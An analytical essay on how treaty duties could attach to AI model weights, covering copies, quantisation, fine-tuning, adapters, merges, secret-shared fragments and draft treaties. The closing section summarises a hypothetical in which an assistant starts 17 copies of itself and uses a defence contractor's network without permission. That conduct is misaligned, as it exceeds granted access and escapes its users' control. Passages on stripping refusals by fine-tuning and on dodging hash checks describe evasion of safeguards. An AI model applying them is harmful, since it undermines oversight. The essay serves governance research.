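# Trained AI models as the object of treaty obligations: copies, derivatives and lineage

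## What is a trained model, and how is it copied and changed?

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. Companies make these files by running long calculations over text, images and other data, and anyone who has a finished file and enough computing power can run the model. An AI treaty could regulate the specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the training runs, the companies, or the file itself. The file differs from the other targets because its owner can duplicate it exactly, a thief can take a copy and leave the original in place, and an outsider with modest resources can turn it into a model that behaves differently.

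### How training produces the file

Engineers begin with an architecture, a plan of the calculation that specifies how many layers of arithmetic there are, how wide each layer is, and how the results of one layer feed into the next. In each layer, the computer multiplies the layer's inputs by stored numbers called weights, also known as parameters. The weights are random at the start, so the output is meaningless.

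Training repeats one cycle many times. The computer predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text and compares its prediction with the token that follows. It then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjusts each weight a little in that direction. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good enough for the same arithmetic to produce essays, working computer code and answers to questions. Nobody chose the final weights, and an engineer can learn almost nothing by looking at one of them.

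A working model consists of its weights and its architecture, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out in discussing what exporting a model would involve. The weights are a list of numbers, and the architecture is a few pages of code that specifies how to combine them. Without the weights, the code produces only noise. Anyone who has both, plus some small and widely available software, can run the model without the training data or the machines that did the training. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, similarly describes weights as the numbers that let anyone with sufficient computing power run their own copy.

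### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

A hypothetical model, Model A, has 1 trillion parameters and was trained with 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). These operations are individual multiplications and additions, and their total over a training run is the training compute. Engineers use a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per token to estimate training compute, if every parameter takes part in every step. By this estimate, Model A was trained on a little over 8 trillion tokens of data.

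If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what a developer gets from an Nvidia H100, a 2022 data-centre chip, then 10,000 chips need nearly five months to train Model A. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the chips cost about $70 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses how states could check one another's AI work on this scale, with thousands of high-end chips in use for months.

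Training produces a file small enough to fit on a pocket-sized drive. At 2 bytes per parameter, a common precision, Model A takes up 2 terabytes, which can be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. A copy is a file with the same weights as the original, wherever it is stored. It performs exactly as the original does and does not wear out, and making it leaves the original unchanged.

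Quantisation shrinks the file further by storing each weight at lower numerical precision, which also makes the model cheaper to run. A two-byte (16-bit) weight can take 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit weight can take only 16. Rounding every weight of Model A to 4 bits reduces the file from 2 terabytes to 0.5 terabytes, with some loss of quality that is often small. It also lets people with less hardware use the model. To run the model at a reasonable speed, they need enough chips to hold all the weights in the chips' own memory. With 80 gigabytes on each chip, the 2-terabyte version needs at least 25 chips, which means several linked servers, while the 0.5-terabyte version fits in a single server with eight. Almost none of the numbers in the smaller file need match their counterparts in the larger one, so whether it is still "Model A" depends on how "Model A" is defined.

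The model is easy to copy, but whoever takes the file still needs chips to run it. Getting those chips is far easier than training the original, which took 10,000 chips and five months.

### The life of Model A

When the main training run ends, Model A predicts text well, but it will continue a harmful request, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe, as readily as a harmless one. The developer therefore trains it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. Part of this further training is safety training, which is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. Safety training adjusts the same trillion numbers as the main run, so the file contains no separate safety component that an inspector could identify or a lawyer could name. Developers tend to keep earlier versions, and if this one does, it now stores two versions of Model A, one with safety training and one without.

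Copies of a trained model spread in the ordinary course of business. The developer might keep one in the cluster that trained the model, one in a backup store, and several in data centres on different continents, near customers. An outside laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities may hold another. Each group of servers that starts up the model also loads its weights from disk into chip memory, so hundreds of copies of a popular model exist at once, most of them temporary.

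The public's access to a model depends on how the developer releases it. Under hosted access, people use the model over a network while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that a user of Anthropic's model Fable sends a prompt and receives a reply without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. The provider can put filters around the model, refuse a customer, or turn the service off. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from both. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality and, as Rozenshtein recounts, withdrew the models from everyone within hours.

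Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, making the model an open-weight model. The developer can later take down its own download page, but it cannot shut off copies on other people's machines, and the people who run those copies decide which filters to keep.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation than the original training took. A company that wants Model A to draft patent applications might train it on 100 million tokens of them, about as much text as a thousand books. By the same rule of thumb, this would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, around one part in 80,000 of the original training compute. On 256 of the chips described above, at the same speed, it would take less than two hours and cost under $1,000. The result would be a new 2-terabyte file in which many of the weights have shifted slightly. The same procedure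 with other data can teach the model chemistry or weaken its refusals. If a model's weights are open, anyone can do this unobserved. Some providers of hosted models also offer fine-tuning as a service and keep the altered weights on their own servers.

The patent-drafting model is a derivative of Model A, meaning a model made by altering, combining or imitating earlier models. Fine-tuning is one way to make a derivative. A developer can also train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed, or average the weights of two models into a merged model. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another and doesn't require access to the other model's weights. The chain of descent from Model A through its derivatives is its lineage, and any model in the chain can have copies and derivatives of its own.

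The monitoring methods that Baker and colleagues survey deliberately exclude smaller uses of computing power. A treaty that relied on those methods could detect the training of Model A but would miss the patent-drafting version, which takes less computing power to make.

### What a treaty could require

A treaty is a written agreement by which states bind themselves under international law. A treaty duty is something a state that is party to the treaty must do or must not do. Because the duty falls on the state, if a private company holds Model A, the company's government has to pass a law or issue an order that applies to it.

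A treaty duty has a party, a verb and an object, as in "each party shall not transfer any covered model". A covered model is one that the treaty defines as subject to its duties. Arms-control treaties tend to list several verbs. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, states undertake not to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer chemical weapons, among other things. For trained models, nine verbs cover most of what a drafter might want, and copies and descendants cause a different difficulty for each verb.

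| Verb | A possible duty concerning Model A | What the drafter would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Make | Not to train a model like it | Does the patent company "make" a model in its two hours, or did only the original developer do so? |
| Possess | Not to hold it | Does the 4-bit file count? Does a backup that everyone has forgotten? |
| Declare | To report that it exists | Is there one declaration for the model, or one for each copy and each fine-tuned version? |
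| Secure | To guard it against theft | Must a customer who holds a derivative guard it as closely as the developer guards the original? |
| Transfer | Not to send it abroad | Is hosted access a transfer, when answers cross the border and the weights do not? |
| Publish | Not to release its weights | If someone posts only a fine-tuned version, have they published Model A? |
| Modify | Not to alter it in specified ways, such as undoing its safety training | How large must a change be, and is quantisation one? |
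| Run | Not to operate it, or only under conditions | Do the conditions apply to each running copy, and to derivatives that other people run? |
| Destroy | To delete it | Which copies must go, and must the derivatives go with them? |

Much of the difficulty in applying treaty obligations to AI models comes from the word "model", which can mean either a particular file on a disk or the set of numbers that many files share. "The novel" can similarly mean a book on a shelf or the text in every printed copy. The distinction rarely matters for a physical weapon, because a state that cuts up a missile no longer has that missile. But a developer that holds five copies of Model A and deletes four has complied with a duty to destroy four files without losing any of its ability to run the model.

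Bans on making and possessing a model also differ in how many people could break them. Only an organisation with thousands of chips can make Model A from scratch, and it does so once, over months. Anyone with a disk and a source to copy from can possess the model, for as long as the file lasts. A ban on making therefore concerns a handful of organisations, while a ban on possessing could concern a very large number of individuals once the weights are public.

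Declaring is different again, because the information comes from the party under the duty. Baker and colleagues, writing about large-scale use of chips, use "declared" to mean self-reported. They divide checking into two tasks: confirming that the declared activity was what the party said it was, and confirming that there was no undeclared activity. The second task looks harder for files, since a copy of Model A can be hidden in a drawer without the power and land that a data centre needs.

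### The law in late 2026

No treaty in force specifically regulates the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models. The closest to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024 and is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five.

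The convention's entry into force would change little for Model A's file. According to the Council of Europe (2026), the convention aims to make the use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers what people do with AI over a system's lifetime, and a state could comply without counting copies of any model. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private actors through its AI Act, which illustrates how a duty on a state reaches a company.

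Diplomacy on AI picked up in autumn 2026 but produced no treaty. On 22 September, the leaders of more than twenty countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign. Four days later, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI to be held in November and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, which imposes no obligations regarding any model, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). On 11 November, the Russian newspaper Kommersant ran an article whose headline says that five years of talks on AI safety had brought no progress, *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности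 ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026).

The detailed treaty texts that exist are proposals by researchers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose capping the scale of training with FLOP thresholds and checking compliance by tracking AI chips. They believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but acknowledge that states do not yet have the political will to do so.

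## Can a treaty duty attach to a trained model at all?

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships that its signatories had to scrap. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for setting limits below what states already own. A treaty needs roughly five things of any object it regulates: people must be able to identify it, locate it, count it, attribute it to someone, and destroy or disable it. Inspectors could do all five with a battleship, which they could find in port and watch being cut up. A treaty can still work if an object falls short on one of these. Nuclear material has no equivalent of a hull number, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks it by quantity and backs up the accounts with seals and cameras, as Gomes (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

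### Weights against the five requirements

An exact file is easy to identify by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Two files with the same hash are identical for all practical purposes. If a treaty annex listed the hash of Model A, an inspector could check a suspect file within hours. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the 4-bit version would not match. To cover that version, a drafter has to describe the model by some broader property. An inspector can read the number of parameters from the file, but not how much computation went into training the model or whether it could help someone build a weapon.

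Locating a model file is much harder than locating the machines that made it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-class chips, and that larger ones are detectable from their size and power draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts weights with fissile material, whose physical bulk limits how it moves, but also cites a finding that the terabyte size of frontier models may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect. That helps a developer who is watching traffic on its own network, but does little for a foreign inspector looking for a copy that the developer made on purpose.

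Counting copies is possible in principle, but the number would mean little. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, and the limit was meaningful because every warhead was costly to make and added to the damage a side could do. Extra copies of Model A cost almost nothing and add no new ability. Many copies also exist from the start, because developers train frontier models by running many instances of the weights on different hardware and save numerous intermediate versions, called checkpoints (*The Closing Window*, 2026). The number of copies running at once matters more, and that depends on chips.

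Attribution works well while the weights stay with the developer and its contractors, because a government knows whom to contact. It stops working once the weights are published. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users were increasingly uploading their own altered versions. A government may be able to trace an uploader, but it has little hope of listing everyone who downloaded the file.

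Destruction is the hardest treaty duty to apply to weights. The developer can delete every copy it knows of, but *The Closing Window* argues that proving this to other states could be infeasible. Tamper-proof logs of the training run would not prove it, because someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, such as their power use. This would be far easier for the developer than for an outside thief. The paper calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". The standard of proof is also high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

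Disabling a model is more practical than destroying it, but only while the provider alone holds the weights, as was the case when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

Most of these results depend on who has the file. Weights held by a few known organisations are a fairly ordinary regulated object, except that their deletion is hard to prove. Published weights fail nearly every test except identification of the exact file.

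### The case for regulating the model anyway

The dangerous ability is in the model. The same H100 chip can run a weather simulation or a chemistry model that helps with nerve agents. A rule about chips can limit how much computing someone does, but inspectors have to find out what is running to tell harmless uses from harmful ones.

The model also lasts longer than the other things a treaty might regulate. A training run ends after a few months, and the company may go bankrupt, but its creditors would probably regard the weights as its most valuable asset. Several plausible treaty duties make sense only for an object that still exists after training ends. Baker and colleagues' list of rules that states might agree on includes two such duties: regular testing of frontier models for risks to international security, and international sharing of access to a specific model.

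Rules on training also don't cover models that have already been trained. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more computation than their draft would allow. If a laboratory discovered that one of these models could do something terrible, a treaty that covered only training would place no duty on whoever held the model.

### Encryption or centrifuges?

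Gomes takes the opposing view, arguing that export controls work reasonably well for physical, traceable objects and much less well for software. His example is the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because people could copy the code. He thinks open-weight models "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" (the machines that enrich uranium). He adds that restrictions without some supervised alternative push users towards informal channels and providers in other jurisdictions, where regulators see less.

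The comparison with encryption works well for published weights but less well for secret ones. An encryption method is short enough to print in a book, and a competent programmer can rebuild it from a description. Nobody can rebuild Model A from a description without thousands of chips and several months. Its developer therefore has a period of real control, which governments did not have over encryption after mathematicians published the methods. Gomes allows for this when he accepts that access limits and export controls can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities.

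His alternative is to govern the hardware. Future AI chips would carry a tamper-proof security processor that can check how the chip is used and report on it without revealing private data. He proposes three starting rules. Large training runs would produce a signed record, governed hardware would check in periodically or lose some of its capability, and the most capable models would be bound to approved installations to prevent unauthorised copying. The last rule is a duty about weights, which the chip would enforce. The technology for it is at an early stage. Keyfort, one of the two systems Gomes cites in support, moves a protected program between machines in 0.7 seconds, but the test covered programs with up to 16 kilobytes of stored state, and Model A is more than 100 million times larger than that.

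Gomes also acknowledges a more basic gap in hardware rules. A rule that works through data-centre chips does not cover a model running on a laptop. Free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud provider can see them. In February 2026, the Qwen3.5 family of open-weight models came with official instructions and quantised versions for local use.

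Some hardware much larger than a laptop would also go unmonitored. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Model A needs 25 chips at full precision, so it would have to run in a monitored facility, but the 4-bit version needs only eight and would not. A small company could therefore run a frontier-sized model on about $250,000 of unmonitored hardware.

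There is a similar dispute about existing chips. Gomes is willing to tolerate old, ungoverned chips for some years because their share of the total will shrink as new ones ship. Scher and colleagues reject this reasoning. They care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips, since those chips can do the same damage however many monitored ones exist elsewhere. They seem right about large training runs, because a hidden stock of old chips would be enough to carry one out. For everyday misuse, a shrinking share may be good enough.

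The advantage of a rule on weights comes before a model is released, when one developer has the file and is deciding whether to publish it. A law can also forbid someone to run a small model on a laptop at home, but the police are no more likely to notice than a chip inspector is.

### What the drafts chose

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The thresholds in the treaty proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Model A, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would exceed all of them but fall below the 10^26 threshold in two American measures, President Biden's 2023 executive order and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and inspectors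 can find the chips that training requires.

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed of those discussed here. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto over a technical body that runs the system. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and inspect runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They would move large chip clusters into declared facilities within 120 days and track new chips from the factory. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient.

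The draft lets existing models stay in use. The commentary says it isn't feasible to stop people using weights that developers have already released, so the draft limits only how much further anyone may train them. The commentary also says that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous. Training needs far faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could restrict the cables to prevent training while still allowing people to run models.

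This works only if existing models are safe enough to leave alone. Scher and colleagues concede that if someone has already trained a model that could cause catastrophe in use, governments "must apply controls to both inference and training", where inference means running a finished model. They say these controls would be more invasive and give this as a reason to stop early. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously this dangerous. The draft's permissive treatment of finished weights depends on that judgement, which does not cover later models.

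Even this draft includes a duty about weights. When inspectors monitor a training run, the state must hand over checkpoints on request, including the final model. The technical body would then hold its own copies and have to guard them.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, a much shorter draft written by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, goes further on finished models. Each state would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above a threshold that starts at 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes, and would regulate systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP.

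On its face, the draft's possession ban would have outlawed all of the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues later counted, including copies on private machines. But its reporting duty covers only concentrations of advanced hardware, so nobody would have to declare models. The draft also has no procedure for surrendering or deleting weights. Its emergency plans mention withdrawing network access to a dangerous model, but this works only while a provider still controls the model.

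The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is a domestic bill that has not passed. It is relevant here because it defines the systems it covers by their capabilities and has an international aim. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) says the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements with the same aim. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system meets the first part of the definition even if it only "can easily be modified to exhibit" the capabilities. *Sen. Bernie Sanders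 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

A capability definition is useful for trained models because it covers any copied, compressed or retrained version that keeps the dangerous capability. The 4-bit version of Model A, for example, is covered if it can still do the forbidden thing. The wording about easy modification also stops a developer from escaping the law by adding refusals that are easy to remove.

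The objection is that the bill's wording covers models already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points to a separate provision under which nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors' own press release said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By the sponsors' description, current frontier models would therefore be illegal to possess. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but its argument rests on the sponsors' words and is hard to rebut from the bill's text. The sponsors could reply that they want a pause on advanced AI anyway, which would justify stopping development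 but is a poor reason to criminalize people who already have such a model on a disk.

Capability definitions also depend on tests that are not yet good enough. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt's wording can alter a model's score considerably, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has said such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Even a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by capability but say that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their draft therefore defines superintelligence by capability but legally presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to create it, so an inspector has to prove only the amount of computation.

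### Which duties suit weights

Duties to secure weights, and not to transfer or publish them, suit weights best because each governs the behaviour of a holder the government can identify. A duty to secure Model A requires its developer to encrypt the files, restrict staff access and watch for large outgoing transfers, and an inspector can check whether it does. A ban on publishing is even easier to police because any violation would be public. A ban on transfer resembles the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear-armed states undertake not to transfer weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", and the United States has already used the idea by listing some model weights for export control. A secret transfer between two governments would be hard to detect, but a company selling weights abroad would at least know that it was breaking the law. All of these duties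 have to take effect before the file spreads, because there is little left to protect afterwards.

A ban on possession suits model weights badly, because a state that says it complies is making a claim about every disk in the country. Most states do criminalise possession of child sexual abuse images, which are as easy to copy as weights. These laws deter people and allow prosecutions, even though nobody supposes that every copy is gone. A treaty could require each state to pass and enforce a similar law on dangerous models. But arms control also has to reassure rivals, and catching some private offenders would not show China what the American government keeps on its own servers.

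A duty to destroy has the same weakness, with more at stake, because states would invoke it for the most dangerous models. Deletion would still be worth requiring. It shuts down the running service and leaves fewer copies to steal, and a state that secretly kept a copy would risk exposure if it used the model widely. But other measures would be needed too. *The Closing Window* recommends that once a developer has created a catastrophically dangerous model, other states at a minimum monitor what that developer runs on its chips and keep watching for weights leaving its premises. It warns that even this may not be enough.

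## Which parts and versions of a model would count?

A duty to secure Model A clearly applies to the file that its developer finished training. But within weeks, the developer and its customers will also hold compressed versions, fine-tuned versions and small add-on files, and the treaty needs a rule for which of these count as Model A. The rule could depend on whether two files contain identical bytes, whether they compute the same function, or whether they have a common origin.

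### Identical bytes

An inspector can use a hash to confirm that a laboratory still has the file it declared. But someone hiding a copy can avoid a match by altering one weight or by saving the same weights in another file format.

A holder can even rearrange the whole file without changing the model's output. Each layer contains many internal units, which have incoming weights that multiply their inputs and outgoing weights that multiply their results on the way to the next layer. For example, a network might have two units, the first with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the second with weights of 5 and 1. For an input x, the output is 3f(2x) + 1f(5x), where f is a fixed operation inside each unit. If an engineer swaps the units, the stored incoming weights change from (2, 5) to (5, 2) and the outgoing ones from (3, 1) to (1, 3), but the output is the same sum in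 a different order, 1f(5x) + 3f(2x).

A layer with M units has M! such orderings (M × (M − 1) × … × 1) (*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, 2026). For 8,192 units, that number has more than 28,000 digits. In attention layers, the parts of a language model that relate each word to the others, an engineer can also multiply one block of weights by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by adjusting another block (Zhao, Walters and Yu, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, 2025). Inspectors could undo a simple reordering by sorting the units into a standard order before hashing, but changing a single weight would still change the hash.

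### Equivalent function

Comparing what two models do avoids this problem, and it seems to handle quantised copies too. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on Finnish patient records. The model scored 95.3% at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, while its memory use fell from 148.2 to 53.6 gigabytes. At 8 bits it scored only 65.1%, and a related model dropped from 94.8% to 11.2%. *Towards Green AI* (2026), which used other models and methods, found that the 8-bit versions kept their accuracy while the 4-bit versions varied. A drafter therefore can't use the number of bits to decide which quantised copies are still the same model.

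Proving that two networks always give the same output is impractical in general. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that the problem is coNP-hard for a simple kind of three-layer network, so no known method is fast in every case. A fast test exists only under special assumptions about the network's shape and weights. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman proved that even for a network with two hidden layers, it is hard to decide whether the output follows a single straight-line formula for all inputs.

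Inspectors could settle for comparing samples of output. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same 25 prompts to two versions of a model, collected about ten answers to each, and measured how often the answers differed, position by position. The test detected typical alterations, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark, about 77% of the time. It could also detect fine-tuning after only 42 training steps. They tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different outputs from Meta's published weights. Some differed more from the original than an entirely different model would have.

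This test is too sensitive for a treaty. It would classify a stolen 4-bit copy of Model A as a different model, which would help the thief. It can also raise false alarms, because the software that runs a model affects its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large differences between instances of the same model even at a reputable provider, and *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which outputs changed even though the weights and settings stayed the same.

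An inspector who can only query a hosted model can't check its file. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 access points from unofficial resellers that claimed to offer well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check based on the answers they returned. Because such checks are probabilistic, Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model only as supporting evidence of a swap.

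A looser test could be whether two models have the same dangerous ability. That works for a treaty that covers every model with the ability, but it can't identify copies of a particular model, because unrelated models from different developers could pass it.

### Common origin

A rule based on where the weights came from covers the reordered, 4-bit and fine-tuned files. But a file carries no reliable label of its origin, so an inspector needs the developer's records or a statistical test of descent. Origin is also a poor guide to danger, because a checkpoint from the first hour of Model A's training has the same origin as the finished model but produces gibberish.

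A workable definition probably has to cover both a model's origin and its function, and use hashes only for record-keeping. Add-on files, blended models and model fragments would be hard to classify even under that definition.

### Adapters

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the most common kind of adapter. The weights in part of a layer form a matrix, a grid with d rows and k columns, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all d × k of them. Hu and colleagues freeze the original matrix, W₀, and train two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The adapted model uses

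W = W₀ + BA

The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the computer can add them, but the adapter file contains only the r(d + k) numbers in B and A, where r, the rank, is small. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter adds 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers to the original 67.1 million, or 0.39%.

With GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Running an adapted version still requires the 350-gigabyte base, but the base and 100 adapters together take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full files. An engineer can also add the adapter's changes, BA, to the base weights once and save the result, W, as an ordinary model file with no separate adapter. Anyone who has the adapter can later subtract BA from W to recover the base.

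Adapters can make more than minor changes to a model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports experiments in which adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but fell behind when there was more to learn than the adapter could store. In reinforcement learning, where training rewards correct answers, even adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, matched full fine-tuning.

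Adapters can also be tiny. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ordinary adapters range from about 2.5 million numbers at rank 1 to 81 million at rank 32, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers on a version of the same model. The model then averaged 50.1% on six mathematics tests. They cite Zeng and colleagues (2025) for the scores of 40.3% before any such training and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion weights. At two bytes each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is short enough to read out over the telephone.

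A treaty that treated the adapter alone as a covered model would control 26 bytes that do nothing without the base model and the recipe for applying them. Most of the ability was probably already in the base model. Morris and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies what a model can already do, and they note that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems.

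A treaty that covers only the base model is simpler, and it is enough when the base is dangerous by itself. It fails when an adapter makes a harmless public base dangerous. A treaty that covers only the combination of base and adapter leaves a different gap, because a company could publish an adapter for a public base and truthfully say that it never published the combination. Whether an adapter matters depends on whether the people who receive it can get the base.

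### Merged models

The simplest way to merge two models is to take a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in Model A, 0.56 in the patent-drafting version and 0.42 in a chemistry version. Averaging the two fine-tuned versions equally gives 0.49. Engineers can also add each version's difference from Model A to Model A's own weight, which gives 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.08 = 0.48. The merged model may have both skills, although the changes can interfere with each other. Subtracting a difference tends to weaken whatever the fine-tuning taught, which could include refusing certain requests.

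Averaging works best when both models descend from the same base. The units of independently trained models are in unrelated orders, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) says that engineers have to align them before blending the weights. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) studies how the same kinds of rearrangement can aid merging. For two models with a trillion weights each, the averaging itself takes about 3 × 10^12 operations, one 17-trillionth of Model A's training compute, so a legal threshold based on the computation spent on a modification would never apply to it.

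If only one parent is covered, it would be a mistake to decide whether the merged model is covered by whether more than half of it comes from that parent, because a share of the weights doesn't measure a share of the ability. When a merge adds differences between models, a share also has no clear meaning. The 0.48 above equals 0.56 + 0.42 − 0.50, so the two fine-tuned versions each contribute 100% and the base contributes minus 100%. Covering every model with any covered parent would be clearer, but it would include a blend with 1% of Model A.

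The best compromise is to presume that the merged model is covered, but let its holder rebut this by showing that the model lacks the ability that brought the parent under the treaty. The person who chose to merge then pays for the testing. If the treaty covers the parent only because of its training compute, there is no ability to test for, and the presumption would have to be final.

### Fragments

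A model that needs 25 chips to run is split across them, with part of the weights on each chip. Four states could split Model A in the same way, each storing a quarter of its layers. No state would possess a working model, but together they could run it by passing intermediate results from one country to the next, without assembling the complete file.

In a mixture-of-experts model, layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. An expert is a slice of one layer and is useless without the rest of the network, so treating each one as a model would be a mistake, even though this design looks easier to divide than others. It would also be a mistake to require every expert to be present, because a holder could then avoid the treaty's obligations by deleting one, probably with very little loss of capability.

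Secret sharing is the hardest case. The digit 7 can be split between two people by giving the first a random digit, say 9, and the second the digit that makes the sum end in 7, which is 8. Neither digit alone reveals anything about the secret. Repeating this for the whole file gives two 2-terabyte files, called shares, that reproduce Model A when combined. Adi Shamir published a more general scheme in 1979, in which, for example, any three of five holders can recover the secret but any two learn nothing. An inspector who found one share could not distinguish it from random data. Treaty parties could also use secret sharing to divide a dangerous model so that no state could run it alone.

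A drafter could deal with most of these cases by asking who can assemble a model. The American legal definition of a machine gun similarly includes a combination of parts from which one can be assembled, if one person possesses or controls the parts. A rule for models might treat a party as holding a covered model if, for at most 1% of the original training cost, it could get one running from weights it has, weights that others have agreed to supply, and anything public. At least one necessary piece would have to be non-public, because otherwise everyone with an internet connection would "hold" every published model.

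This rule covers the four states because they have an agreement and "running" does not require a single assembled file. It covers an adapter if the base model is public, but not if the base is held privately in someone else's laboratory. A cloud company that stores an encrypted copy without the key is not a holder, but the customer with the key is. Deleting one layer does not avoid the rule if retraining that layer is cheap. The rule also draws a rather arbitrary line between unfinished models. Someone with a checkpoint saved 99% of the way through Model A's training would be a holder, because they could finish the training for about $700,000 in chip rent, while someone with a checkpoint from the halfway point would not.

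Its main weakness is that the facts it depends on are hard to prove. Intelligence services would have to find out whether four governments have secretly agreed to combine their files, and experts may disagree about how much it would cost to repair a damaged model.

### Counting things that copy, split and merge

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses the wider problem of telling AIs apart. In its hypothetical example, an assistant trying to improve a home internet connection starts 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Together, they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The assistant and its copies could count as one actor or 18, and some of the other models no longer exist when the FBI arrives. It is also unclear when an agent becomes a different agent if its weights, instructions and memories change gradually.

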